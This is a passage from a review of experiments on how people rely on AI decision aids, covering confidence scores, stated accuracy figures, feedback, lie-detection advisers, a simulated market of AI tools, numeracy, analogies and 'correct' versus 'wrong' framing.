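Confidence scores can still be useful. The experiment compared high scores with low ones, and each participant saw only one kind. Scores that vary more widely can help a user choose which predictions to follow. Suppose half of a tool's predictions are 90% likely to be right and the other half are 50% likely, so the tool is 70% accurate overall. A user who is right 65% of the time on both kinds of case would get 70 cases in 100 right by always following the tool. If she followed only the 90% predictions and used her own judgement for the rest, she would average 77.5.

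That works only if the scores are informative. Rechkemmer and Yin took their scores from four real models, and only one model's confidence was clearly related to whether it was right over the 40 dates. A participant who ignored the scores from the other three would have lost little.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which students were given hard visual puzzles with eight possible answers. In one, 100 students each tried ten puzzles, which the researchers had chosen so that the AI system was right on six. Students without help got 24.6% right, while those who saw the system's answer, alone or with extra information, got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Students who saw the system's probability for each option did best, but with 20 people in each group, the differences between kinds of help were not significant.

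The students did not fully use the information in the system's probabilities. Cohen and colleagues tried a simple rule on the same students' answers, replacing a student's answer with the system's only when the system's first choice was more than 10 percentage points ahead of its second. This raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. The gain might be smaller on other puzzles, since the study used only ten.

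Confidence scores did not improve the accuracy of 80 students who answered questions from the American law school admission test with help from ChatGPT-5. They got 48.5% right when they saw only the system's answer and 47.0% when they also saw its probabilities. The system had often given very high probabilities to wrong answers. A short explanation of every option raised the students' accuracy to 72.5%, well above the system's own 60%. Unlike a probability, an argument about a legal puzzle gives readers something to check against the text. Written explanations gave no such benefit in the visual puzzles, where students would have had to translate words back into shapes.

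The other evidence on confidence scores is mixed. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports that information about an aid's confidence did not help people use the aid more accurately in a task that involved managing unmanned vehicles. It notes that earlier studies found a benefit when participants were doing a second task at the same time. Perhaps people need the scores more when they have no time to check the advice.

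High stated confidence may even make people less willing to accept a tool's judgement. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge statements with the help of a fictitious lie detector. Participants' ratings differed more from the detector's when it showed higher confidence, especially when it rated a statement as a lie. Some of this may come from the scale, because a cautious person who stays near the middle will be further from an extreme rating. The researchers also assigned the confidence levels at random, so ignoring them did not make participants less accurate.

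### Noticing how good a tool is without a tally

Yin and colleagues calculated the scores for their participants, who only had to read two numbers off a screen. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019), participants had to judge the tool's quality for themselves. In that study, 1,156 participants estimated the chance that a defendant would miss court or be rearrested before trial, and 732 estimated the chance that a borrower would default. Each saw 40 cases drawn at random from 300, so the tool performed better for some participants than for others by chance.

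Green and Chen tried five ways of presenting the tool in each setting, which makes ten tests.

| Did participants ... | Yes | No clear relationship | The reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| rate the tool as more accurate when it had done better on their cases? | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| rely on it more for its better predictions? | 1 | 6 | 3 |

Green and Chen take this as a challenge to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's confidence in its warnings.

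The table makes the participants look worse than it should. In eight of the ten tests they never learned what the defendants or borrowers went on to do, so they had little basis for rating the tool. The second question is also very hard. Green and Chen scored each prediction as 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the person reoffended, missed court or defaulted and 0 otherwise. A predicted risk of 30% therefore scores 0.91 if the defendant does not reoffend or miss court, and 0.51 otherwise. Even an expert who agrees that the risk is 30% can't know in advance which score the prediction will get. The results show that people do not learn how good a tool is from a run of its predictions, but they do not show that people would ignore an accuracy figure.

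Participants who learned the outcome after every case did worse than those who saw the same predictions without feedback. In the pretrial setting their average score was 0.751, against 0.774 without feedback and 0.750 for people who had no tool. On the first defendant, before any feedback, 43% gave exactly the tool's estimate. On the remaining 39 defendants, an average of 26% did, and many more estimates were at or near 0% and 100%. Participants apparently concluded that a defendant who had not been rearrested had posed no risk, and that a tool that had put the risk at 30% had been wrong.

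Feedback therefore seems to help when it gives a total with a comparison, but to mislead when it gives single outcomes. The experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure, but *Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022) is consistent with this. Participants were told the algorithm's accuracy and given training and summary feedback on their own accuracy. Those who could compare the two relied on the algorithm selectively.

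Lu and Yin found in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (2021) that people who get no feedback on a model's performance judge it by how often it agrees with them on cases they feel sure about. This is reasonable if they are usually right when they feel sure. But it also leads them to rate a tool highly when it shares their mistakes, even though that tool is the least able to correct those mistakes.

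### When testing overstated the tool's accuracy

Suppose a tool scored 90% in testing but is right only 55% of the time in a new court, where the judge is right 65% of the time without it. If she believes the 90% figure and always follows the tool, she makes 55 correct decisions in 100 instead of 65. If she switches to the tool's answer in only half of the cases where they disagree, she makes 60. The graded response seen in experiments thus halves the harm from an inflated figure, but it also halves the gain from an accurate one.

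A misleading accuracy figure should stop doing harm once the decision-maker sees the tool's real score. In the second speed-dating experiment, participants saw that score on a single screen after 20 cases, and a stated accuracy of 90% then had no detectable advantage over one of 60%. But people who respond this strongly to 20 cases will also give up on a good tool after an unlucky run. If a tool gets 16 of 20 cases right, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 58% to 92%. If it gets 160 of 200 right, the interval runs from about 74% to 85%. Yin and colleagues recommend that designers explain this uncertainty to users.

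An inflated accuracy figure may also lead people to trust a tool less than it deserves. In the second experiment, some people scored below 55% on their own and then learned that the model had scored 55%. They should have followed it more, since it had done better than they had, but those who had read that it was 90% accurate did not, perhaps because they were disappointed.

A stated accuracy can mislead even when the cases have not changed. In a preliminary experiment, Cohen and colleagues told 27 students that the AI system had a historical accuracy of about 76%. The students saw answers from two systems in turn, one that had scored 88% in testing and another that had solved 10 of 16 puzzles, or 63%. The combined figure was too low for the first system and too high for the second, and the students could not tell from it which one deserved more trust.

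Judges are less able than any of these participants to discover that a figure is too high. Nobody shows them the tool's score next to their own. They may hear that a defendant they released on the tool's advice was arrested again, but if they detain someone because of a high risk score, they never find out whether he would have stayed out of trouble. They therefore miss most of the tool's false alarms. The stated figure probably keeps whatever influence it had at the start, because judges have no observed accuracy to replace it with. To check the figure, someone has to record what happens to a few hundred released defendants, including some whom judges released even though the tool flagged them.

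## Revealing how good or bad a lie-detection tool is

Judges rarely see how a tool performs on their own cases, so its stated accuracy may be the only thing that could keep them from relying on a bad one. Most of the tools in the experiments so far were better than the people who used them, so those experiments provide little evidence on whether stating a tool's accuracy protects people from bad tools. Lie detection is a better place to look because researchers there have tested tools that were worse than useless.

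### Two impostors and an AI adviser

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) used transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, an American television show of the 1950s. Three contestants claim to be the same person, such as a mountaineer or a former senator, and a panel questions them. The real one must answer truthfully, but the other two may lie. Participants read the transcripts and guessed which of the three was real, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

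An AI system based on GPT-4 had already guessed the answers to 132 transcripts and got 56% right. The researchers chose three sets of five from these transcripts so that the system was right once in the first set, twice in the second and three times in the third. The same system could therefore serve as a poor, a middling and a good adviser.

Each of the 545 participants made their own guesses on one set of five transcripts, then saw the AI's guess beside each of their own and chose which to submit. About half learned nothing about the AI's accuracy. The others read about it in the instructions and again beside every guess. Those of them with the poor adviser read that the AI had "correctly identified the real John or Jane Doe" for one of the five transcripts, "equal to a 20% accuracy rate". The figure described the same cases they were judging, so they had no reason to wonder whether it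 applied.

| Adviser | People | First guesses right | Switched to the AI's guess | Final guesses right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor (20%), hidden | 91 | 30.1% | 21.5% | 25.5% |
| Poor (20%), disclosed | 91 | 25.5% | 13.6% | 25.1% |
| Middling (40%), hidden | 89 | 39.8% | 24.3% | 37.5% |
| Middling (40%), disclosed | 90 | 41.8% | 17.1% | 44.0% |
| Good (60%), hidden | 94 | 37.4% | 24.9% | 47.9% |
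| Good (60%), disclosed | 90 | 36.2% | 22.9% | 46.2% |

The switching column is a share of all guesses, so it is lower than the switch fraction, which counts only disagreements.

People who did not know how bad the poor adviser was ended up 4.6 points below their unaided level, compared with 0.4 points for people who knew, which is no real change. Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that disclosure restored people's ability to detect the truth.

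That is a generous reading, because both groups finished with about 25% right. The first group went from 137 correct guesses to 116, and the second went from 116 to 114. The second group had started lower by chance, before reading anything about the AI, so it had fewer correct guesses to lose. Adjusting for the unequal start would put the benefit of disclosure somewhere between nothing (comparing final scores) and about four correct guesses in 100 (comparing the changes). The researchers' test of the larger figure (p = 0.03) also treats one person's five guesses as if five people had made them, which overstates the strength of the evidence.

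The evidence for an effect on behaviour is stronger. Disclosing the AI's accuracy cut switching to its answer by more than a third when the AI was poor and by nearly a third when it was middling. Both results hold after allowing for each person having made five guesses. But people who knew that the AI was right one time in five still switched to its answer 62 times, perhaps because they hoped it was right about that transcript.

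### Good news that was no news

Telling people how accurate the good adviser was made almost no difference. They gained about ten points from its advice and switched about equally often whether or not they knew its accuracy.

People's expectations seem to explain this. At the end, participants who had no accuracy figure estimated how many of the AI's five guesses were right, and the average was just under three for each of the three advisers. A figure of 60% therefore matched what participants already believed, while 40% and 20% were lower than they expected. Among those without a figure, switching was about 4.4 points higher for each additional correct guess they expected from the AI. At that rate, learning that the poor adviser had got one right instead of the expected 2.7 should reduce switching by about 7 points, and the actual reduction was 8. For the middling adviser, the same calculation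 gives a reduction of 4 points, and the actual reduction was 7.

Users of the good adviser were still right only 46% to 48% of the time, though they would have been right 60% of the time if they had always followed it. On average they thought their own first guesses had a 60% chance of being right, when the true figure was about 37%. Someone who believes she is as accurate as the AI has no reason to switch to its answer, and telling users how accurate the AI was did not correct their estimates of their own accuracy.

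Final accuracy differed significantly only with the middling adviser, at 44.0% with disclosure and 37.5% without. This is odd because the adviser was almost exactly as accurate as the participants, so switching more or less often should make no difference on average. About two of the 6.5 percentage points come from the disclosure group's more accurate initial guesses, and the rest from which guesses people switched. Those who knew the adviser's accuracy made 77 switches and gained a net ten correct guesses, while those who did not made 108 and lost a net ten. Knowing that the adviser was often wrong may have made people choose more carefully, but this difference in switching results could be chance (p = 0.09).

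### Stated accuracy and confident accusations

In 2025, Loconte and colleagues tested a fictitious lie detector with a stated accuracy of either 54% or 89%, which roughly matched how often it was right. Each verdict also had a randomly assigned confidence level, on a five-step scale from "indecisive" to "very confident". Participants read ten statements about operations, car accidents and missed deadlines at work. They rated each on a slider from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), with the detector's own rating on a similar slider above.

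Loconte and colleagues predicted that the effect of the detector's confidence would depend on its accuracy. If the detector was accurate, people would stay closer to its rating as it became more confident. If it was right only 54% of the time, its confidence would be worth little and would make no difference.

The results looked like the opposite of the prediction, which was right only that accuracy and confidence would interact. People tended to stray further from more confident verdicts, especially accusations, and this tendency was stronger with the 54% detector. But the result depends a good deal on using the distance between the two ratings as the measure. Adding the average distances to the middle of each confidence band shows roughly where people put their own sliders.

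| Detector's verdict | Detector's rating | Ratings with the 54% detector | Ratings with the 89% detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie, least confident | −5 | +1 | +3 |
| Lie, most confident | −45 | −6 | −19 |
| True, least confident | +5 | +11 | +13 |
| True, most confident | +45 | +22 | +30 |

People became more suspicious as the detector's accusations became more confident. Their ratings moved about half as far as the detector's when its stated accuracy was 89%, and about a sixth as far when it was 54%. The detector's confidence therefore influenced people more when its stated accuracy was higher, which is close to the original prediction. The distance between their ratings and the detector's still grew as it became more confident, because theirs moved less.

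The interaction is also fragile, since it disappears when the analysis includes the 120 people whom the researchers had excluded, mostly for failing attention checks. But 52 of them had failed to recall the stated accuracy, and that number can hardly affect how people treat a confident verdict if they don't remember it.

People still held back from confident accusations. A rating of −19 is a mild response to a detector that is right 89% of the time and nearly certain that someone is lying. One of two explanations Loconte and colleagues offer is that people overrate their own ability to spot lies. On a ten-point scale where higher numbers meant "my performance is better", even people with the 89% detector gave an average answer of about 6, slightly in their own favour. Those who thought themselves better also departed further from the detector's ratings, but the correlation was 0.34, so overconfidence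 can explain only part of people's caution.

The other explanation is truth-default theory, which holds that people assume others are honest unless they have a strong reason for suspicion. A verdict without an explanation gives people no reasons, however confident it is, and wrongly calling someone a liar has bad social consequences. In this study, though, nobody suffered if a participant got it wrong. Participants also toned down confident verdicts that a statement was true, which this theory does not explain.

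Holding back made people less accurate when they had the 89% detector. Their ratings had an AUC of 0.76, against 0.90 for the detector's own. With the 54% detector, the AUCs were 0.57 and 0.54, which are not significantly different. Every participant had the detector and saw an accuracy figure for it, so the experiment can't show whether the low figure protected anyone from being misled. The 54% detector probably couldn't have made people's judgements much worse anyway, because untrained people do about as well as chance at telling lies from truth.

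### Ten systems to choose from

The users of these lie detectors could only accept or reject one tool's advice. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) gave people ten tools at once. Their experiment builds on the economic idea of a "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones.

The 330 participants made 30 decisions each, ten about possible skin cancers, ten about loan applications and ten about fake hotel reviews. For each decision, they could decide themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems, and afterwards they learned whether the answer was right. In the researchers' model, good systems are right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were poor, and participants did not know how many.

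Some participants saw no information about the systems. Others saw an accuracy label, which the researchers call partial disclosure. All the good systems had a label of about 90%. Two-thirds of the poor ones had a label of about 65%, but the other third also had about 90%, like products that do well in testing but fail in use. The label could therefore identify only two-thirds of the poor systems. Another 30 people, who faced nine poor systems, saw both the label and a rating of the data behind each system, and the rating identified all the poor ones.

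Erlei and colleagues compared people's choices with those of someone who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. If *g* of the ten systems are good and *b* are poor, the chance that a system with a high label is good is *g* / (*g* + *b*/3). With four good systems and six poor ones, that is 4/(4 + 2), or two-thirds. Picking a system with a high label should give the right answer in 65% of cases (two-thirds of 90% plus one-third of 15%), compared with 45% for a random pick.

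| | 3 poor systems | 6 poor systems | 9 poor systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy, random pick | 68% | 45% | 23% |
| Expected accuracy, high label | 81% | 65% | 34% |
| Delegations to a poor system, no labels | 32.1% | 56.6% | 92.2% |
| Delegations to a poor system, with labels | 5.5% | 34.6% | 84.5% |
| Extra correct decisions in ten with labels | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 (not significant) |

Partial disclosure clearly helped when three or six of the systems were poor, adding 12 and 8 correct decisions per 100 respectively. Those gains are much larger than any that came from giving people an accuracy figure for a single tool in the experiments described so far.

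The labels helped people choose between systems, but not decide whether to use one. The researchers assumed that people would be right about 55% of the time on their own. Such a person should delegate with three poor systems, with six only if she can see the labels, and with nine only if she has full information. But people with labels delegated about as often as people without them in all three markets. With nine poor systems, participants still delegated about a third of their decisions, even though a system with a high label gave them only a 34% chance of being right. They also chose poor systems more often than the 75% expected if they had picked at random among systems with high labels, so some had probably picked systems whose low labels showed they were poor.

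Full disclosure brought a larger gain, about three more correct decisions in every ten than with no information. Yet people delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, even when they could always find a system that was right 90% of the time. By making the rest themselves, they got about five fewer answers right out of 30.

The experiment gave labels a better chance of helping than a real market would, because participants knew exactly how often a poor system carried a high label. The poor systems were also strangely bad. They were right 15% of the time on yes-or-no questions, so doing the opposite of what they advised would have been right 85% of the time, but participants could not do that. Even so, accuracy figures seem more useful to a court or hospital choosing which tool to buy than to a judge or doctor who has to work with the one it bought.

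### Why the bail experiments came out differently

People's bail decisions hardly changed when Engel and Grgić-Hlača told them that the machine predictions had low accuracy, whereas a 20% figure made game-show participants switch much less. The most likely reason is that an AI that is right one time in five, when blind guessing is right one time in three, is far worse than people expect. A risk tool that is right about two times in three is probably not, but the bail researchers did not ask their participants what they expected. Stating the accuracy also had little effect for the good lie-detection adviser, whose 60% matched expectations, and in the speed-dating experiment, where the figure was 70%.

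Plain wording may explain some of the game-show figure's effect, but it can't explain all of it. That figure was a simple count of correct guesses on the same five transcripts, shown beside every decision. The good adviser's figure was just as plain and had no effect, and rewriting the Wisconsin warnings in plain language made no difference to bail decisions.

People who saw no accuracy figure also switched to the poor adviser's answer in 21.5% of their guesses, so there was more reliance to reduce than in the bail experiments.

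Having better judgement than the tool has less effect on how people react to an accuracy figure than on whether reacting helps them. Game-show participants greatly overrated their own guesses, so they would have felt safe relying on themselves in any case. On the poor adviser's transcripts they were right 28% of the time, worse than chance but better than the AI's 20%, so ignoring the AI was the right choice. In the earlier bail experiment, the program was more accurate than the participants, so a warning that made them ignore it would have led them to give fewer correct answers. The largest gains came in the simulated market, where people who avoided a poor system could use a good one instead of relying on their own guesses.

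## Explaining a 75% accuracy figure to people who are good or bad with numbers

Figures of 60% and 70% may have had so little effect in the game-show and speed-dating experiments because many people do not know what to do with such numbers. If so, a better explanation should help, especially for people with low numeracy, who have trouble understanding and using numbers such as percentages and probabilities.

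But a clearer explanation of the 75% would leave two problems unsolved. A loan officer who understands that a tool is right 75% of the time still needs to know roughly how often she is right without it. Even if she knows both numbers, she may be unwilling to give up an answer she has already reached.

### Tests and self-ratings

Researchers measure numeracy with a short test or by asking people to rate themselves. One common test includes conversions, such as working out what percentage of tickets win a car if the chance is 1 in 1,000. The Berlin Numeracy Test is harder. In one question, a town has 500 people in a choir, of whom 100 are men, and 500 people outside it, of whom 300 are men. Test-takers have to work out the chance that a man from the town is in the choir, which is 100 in 400, or 25%. A judge needs the same kind of reasoning to get from a tool's hit and false alarm rates to a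 flagged defendant's chance of reoffending.

The Subjective Numeracy Scale instead asks people how good they are with things like fractions and percentages, and whether they prefer numbers to words. It is less stressful than a test, but it also measures confidence, since people who overrate their skill with numbers will score highly.

Numeracy affects how people read risks. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) cites an experiment in which numerate people could tell risks apart with the help of a chart, but less numerate people could do so only when they also saw each risk compared with smoking some number of cigarettes a day. The researchers wondered whether an everyday comparison would likewise help people understand an accuracy figure.

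### Weather forecasts, vaccines and French trains

In the main experiment, 281 people accepted or rejected ten loan applications, using twelve facts about each applicant, such as income and credit history. They earned ten pence for every correct decision. After deciding on each application, they saw an AI system's advice and could change their answer. One group saw only the advice, and another also read that the system was 75% accurate. A third group read the figure with an analogy: the system was about as reliable as the five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca covid vaccine or the punctuality of French trains.

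| | Advice only | Advice and "75%" | Advice, "75%" and analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87 | 92 | 102 |
| Correct final decisions | 54% | 55% | 48% |

The figure alone had no detectable effect on how often people followed the advice or how often they were right. The result is compatible with anything from about 3 fewer correct decisions in 100 to about 5 more. People who read an analogy made significantly fewer correct decisions than the others, although they did not follow the advice significantly less. All three groups gave similar answers to a trust questionnaire.

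How readers interpret an analogy depends on what they already think of the thing being compared to the tool. One participant believed that weather forecasts are mostly wrong and "thought the same of the system". Another distrusted the comparison with French trains because they had found the trains highly efficient, and several had never taken a French train. Of the 102 people who saw an analogy, 57 criticised it, including 14 who said the percentage had been clear enough without it.

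A second study, with 248 new people, tested whether a better analogy would have worked. Everyone judged twelve loans in three sets of four, with a different analogy for each set, and the system was right on three of the four loans in each set. On a six-point scale, participants rated their familiarity with weather forecasts at 5.1, the vaccine at 4.7 and French trains at 1.7. Yet they followed the advice and made correct judgements about equally often with all three analogies. Because every loan came with an analogy, the study can't confirm that analogies do harm.

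Numeracy made little difference in either study. The table compares the quarter of participants in the first study who rated their own numeracy highest, the quarter who rated it lowest, and everyone in between.

| Self-rated numeracy | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that matched the system's advice | 69% | 69% | 71% |
| Switch fraction | 39% | 44% | 41% |
| Correct final decisions | 50% | 52% | 55% |

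None of these differences was statistically significant. Among people who read an analogy, the correlations between numeracy and the measures of reliance and correctness all lay between −0.09 and 0.07.

He and colleagues conclude that limited understanding of the 75% figure was not why people relied on the system too little. They may be right, because 75% is an easy number, but they did not test whether participants understood it. Participants' ratings of how understandable the system was did not differ significantly between the groups, so there is no sign that the analogies explained anything. People who knew the subject of their analogy well gave higher ratings but followed the advice no more than others did. This is some evidence for the conclusion, although people can feel they understand a number when they don't.

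### Ten awkward loans

The system's accuracy on the ten loans in the main experiment is unclear. He and colleagues chose the loans with a simple statistical model, taking six that the model got right and four that it got wrong, which suggests an accuracy of 60%. But they later state that the system was right on seven.

The results support a figure of seven correct out of ten. On every loan, some people followed wrong advice and others rejected right advice, so the advice on each loan must have varied from person to person. Across all the loans, each kind of mistake made up about 24% of final decisions. When the two kinds are equally common, people agree with the system exactly as often as it is right. They agreed with it in about 70% of decisions, so it was right about 70% of the time. With ten loans, that is the closest it could get to 75% without going over.

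The choice of loans is a bigger problem. Twenty people who judged the same ten loans without advice were right 43% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. They got 68% of the easier loans right and 20% of the harder ones. A sensible reading of the numbers, at least by the statistical model, gives the wrong answer on four of the ten. Someone good with numbers could easily make the same mistakes as the model, which may have hidden any advantage of numeracy.

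Participants had no way to know that the loans were so misleading. They practised on the two examples that the statistical model had got right with the most confidence.

### Did people overrate themselves?

In the view of He and colleagues, participants relied on the system too little because they overestimated their own skill. Participants finished with 52 correct decisions in 100, and always following the system would have given them 70. They started with 43, if their first answers were as accurate as those of the twenty people without advice. They disagreed with the system about 52 times in 100 and switched to its answer in about 22 of those cases. If they had chosen those 22 at random, they would have finished with about 54 correct decisions. So they switched too seldom and apparently didn't know when to switch.

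Participants' overestimation of their own accuracy is a plausible reason for the first failing, but nobody asked them how often they thought they were right. The overestimate would also have to be large, because a person who is right 43% of the time but thinks it is 60% still has good reason to follow a system that is right 75% of the time.

He and colleagues point out that people who rated their numeracy highly relied on the system less, but the differences were small and could easily be due to chance. If high self-ratings partly reflect overconfidence, the near absence of a link between numeracy and reliance counts slightly against their explanation that people overestimated their own judgement. Overestimation also does not explain why the analogies did harm, since a remark about trains gives people no reason to think better of their own judgement. He and colleagues suggest that the analogies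 made the system's mistakes more vivid and its advice seem riskier. If so, people who saw the analogies should have followed the advice clearly less, but they did not. The analogy group may have started with worse first answers, which the published results do not compare.

*Knowing About Knowing*, which He published the same year with Lucie Kuiper and Gadiraju, measured overestimation directly. Its 249 participants answered hard, four-option logic questions with help from an AI system that was right on four questions in every six. After the first six, they guessed how many they had got right with its help.

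| Guess compared with actual score | Too low | Correct | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch fraction | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Correct final answers | 72% | 61% | 45% |

People who overestimated their scores followed the system much less. But rejecting good advice may have made them count as overestimators, because the measure subtracts the actual score from the guess. Suppose two people both guess that they got four answers right. The one who accepted good advice did get four, but the one who rejected it got two and so counts as overestimating her score, whatever her reason for rejecting it. If overconfidence made people stick to their own view, they should also have been better at keeping right answers when the advice was wrong. They were worse at this on the study's measure, with an RSR of 0.27 against 0.41 for people who guessed their scores correctly. Each person had at most two chances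 to do this, so the measure is rough.

Some participants then took a four-question tutorial, which showed them the correct answers and explained their mistakes. Accuracy afterwards rose from 46% to 51% among those who had overestimated their scores, and fell from 73% to 55% among those who had underestimated them. According to the study, this suggests that the tutorial may help people who overestimate themselves and hurt those who underestimate themselves. But much of the change could be due to chance. People who score higher than they expect have often been lucky, and people who score lower have often been unlucky, so on six new questions both groups' scores will tend to move towards the average, which was 57% over the whole experiment. The study compared each group with its own earlier results, not with similar people who had no tutorial. Across all participants, the tutorial had no significant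 effect on accuracy.

The game-show and speed-dating participants provide better evidence that people misjudge themselves. The game-show participants greatly overrated their own guesses, and the speed-dating participants relied on the model more once they had seen their own scores. Neither result shows how much of the under-reliance on the loan system came from people overestimating themselves.

### Where mathematical skill may matter

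In *Misplaced Trust*, Harini Suresh, Natalie Lao and Ilaria Liccardi gave 175 adults 22 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, logic and machine learning instead of relying on self-ratings. About four in five participants had at least a four-year degree, but fewer than 28% correctly answered the question on false positives and false negatives. This suggests that many general readers may misunderstand a tool's published false positive rate.

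Self-ratings were a poor guide to people's knowledge of machine learning. People with the lowest machine-learning scores were spread almost evenly over the five levels of self-rated knowledge, and more of them called themselves experts than in either of the higher-scoring groups. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on the self-ratings in the loan studies, although people may find it easier to judge their own skill with percentages than their knowledge of machine learning.

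Participants then judged which of two similar animals was in a photograph, or which of two photographs showed more people. For some questions they saw a real AI system's recommendation, alone or with short videos about the system. One video gave the system's accuracy on that type of picture, which ranged from 72% to 93%.

| | Animals | Crowds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without a recommendation | 59% | 72% |
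| Gave the system's answer after seeing it | 84% | 78% |
| Change in accuracy when the recommendation was right | +31 points | +18 points |
| Change in accuracy when it was wrong | −36 points | −36 points |

The videos made people follow the system somewhat more, whether it was right or wrong. Among those who watched the accuracy video, a higher stated accuracy was not associated with following the system more.

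Suresh and her colleagues conclude that people trust recommendations when they should not. But they chose the questions so that half of the recommendations were wrong, while the accuracies given in the videos were 72% or higher. Someone who is right 59% of the time and hears that a system is right 80% should follow it. On the animal questions, following the system as readily as they did lowered participants' scores by about 2 correct answers in 100. If the system had been right 80% of the time, following it just as readily would have raised their scores by about 18 in 100.

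Mathematical skill seems to have helped people use what they learned about the system. Among participants with a middling knowledge of machine learning, those who were good at mathematics and logic resisted wrong recommendations better than those who were not, but only when they had to watch the videos. The two groups did about equally well when they saw the recommendation alone. On some animal questions, the video showed that the system gave both animals low and nearly equal probabilities, a clear sign that it was guessing. After watching, people who were good at mathematics tended to reject the system's answer more often, while people who were weak at mathematics tended to follow it more often. Most of these differences were too small to rule out chance.

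That pattern would make sense, because a single figure of 75% takes little skill to understand, whereas probabilities that change from case to case help only people who can read them. The loan experiments may therefore have tested for an effect of numeracy where numeracy could make little difference.

Newer studies have not settled the question. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* measured participants' numeracy but kept the data for a possible follow-up. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people looking for health information with language models, measured AI literacy instead. Information about the risk of errors brought the trust of people with low AI literacy closer to that of the high-literacy group. Only the high-literacy group became more confident about deciding when to rely on the model. People who prefer not to think analytically lost the most confidence. These results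 concern trust and confidence, not whether people made correct decisions. They are also the few statistically significant results from about ten comparisons, so some may be due to chance.

### Keeping an answer against better advice

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found a small link between tested numeracy and the use of algorithmic advice. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then told them that either an algorithm or other people had estimated it at 163 pounds (he weighed 164). On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they thought it came from people. Those who scored higher on an 11-question numeracy test moved further towards the algorithm's estimate (a correlation of 0.21), but not towards other people's. Numeracy therefore explains about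 4% of the variation in how much people used the algorithm's advice, in an experiment that gave them no accuracy figure.

In a later experiment by the same researchers, people who said they were more familiar with algorithms took less advice from any source. In the earlier experiment, people with higher test scores had used an algorithm more. The tasks and the kinds of knowledge were different, but the contrast is another reason to prefer tests to self-ratings.

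People sometimes expect an algorithm to do better than they would. Logg and colleagues asked about 400 people to estimate how US states rank by number of airline passengers. Before making any estimate, participants chose whose answer would decide their bonus. When the choice was between themselves and a statistical model, 66% chose the model. When it was between another participant and the model, 88% chose the model. Participants thus overrated themselves relative to their peers, but most still thought the model would do better than they would. They had no answer of their own to defend yet, whereas the loan participants had already committed to one when the advice appeared.

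Knowing that advice is good may not be enough to make people take it. In another of these experiments, participants learned that an algorithm had based its estimate on the guesses of 314 people. Logg and colleagues argue that participants should have dropped their own guesses, but on average they moved only 34% of the way towards the algorithm's estimate. Some may not have realised how much more accurate an average of 314 guesses is than a single guess. The researchers also cite earlier work in which people followed their intuition while admitting that another answer was more likely to be correct. Teaching such people about percentages or giving them an accurate view of their own skill would not change their minds.

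Willingness to trust machines, unlike numeracy, predicted reliance in both loan studies. In the first, people with a greater general tendency to trust automated systems switched to the advice more often (a correlation of 0.27). They took more of both the right and the wrong advice, but made more correct decisions overall because the system was more accurate than they were. Similarly, in a 2025 experiment with dermatologists, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, those who trusted the system more accepted more of its correct advice but rejected less of its incorrect advice. The test statistics suggest that trust explained about 6% of the variation in accepting correct advice and 4% of the variation in rejecting incorrect advice. The published figures of 24% and 21% appear to be correlations of 0.24 and 0.21 written as percentages.

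Expertise can make people less willing to take advice. Logg and colleagues compared 70 professionals in US national security with 301 lay people on four tasks, including forecasts of geopolitical events. The professionals gave little weight to any advice, so when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than lay people's. Judges and loan officers may react the same way, though they might be easier to persuade if they see a tool's record on their own kind of case.

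A simple rule for using advice, which requires no percentages, is to answer for yourself when you know the answer and otherwise accept the advice. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed an experiment in which people who consulted a language model did better than either people or the model alone. They suspect that part of the gain on factual questions came from people who followed this rule. Those who questioned the model at greater length were less likely to be right. The rule works for facts because people can often tell whether they know one. It is less useful to a loan officer, who may feel sure about an applicant simply because the income and credit history both suggest the same wrong answer.

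## "80% correct" or "20% wrong" in a simulated diagnosis

The loan experiments kept the 75% figure and varied the explanation around it. The figure itself can also be reworded to tell people how often the tool is wrong. "80% correct" and "20% wrong" are equivalent, but equivalent wordings can lead to different decisions. People told of a 26% probability of violence generally made the opposite decision from people told of a 74% probability of no violence. Psychologists call this effect attribute framing. In a 1988 experiment by Levin and colleagues, people rated a medical treatment as more effective when they read that it had a 50% success rate than when they read that it had a 50% failure rate. Doctors are susceptible too, choosing surgery more often when they see the survival rate than when they see the death rate.

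Responding to the wording can be rational. Someone who writes "20% of the recommendations are wrong" could have written "80% are correct", so a reader may take the choice as a hint that the mistakes matter. But a developer who wants people to follow its tool can choose the second wording without saying anything false.

### Earlier tests on automated aids

In a 2005 study by Lacson and colleagues, people looked for one letter among many with the help of an automated aid described as either "80% correct" or "20% incorrect". Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, report that people used the aid differently depending on which description they had read.

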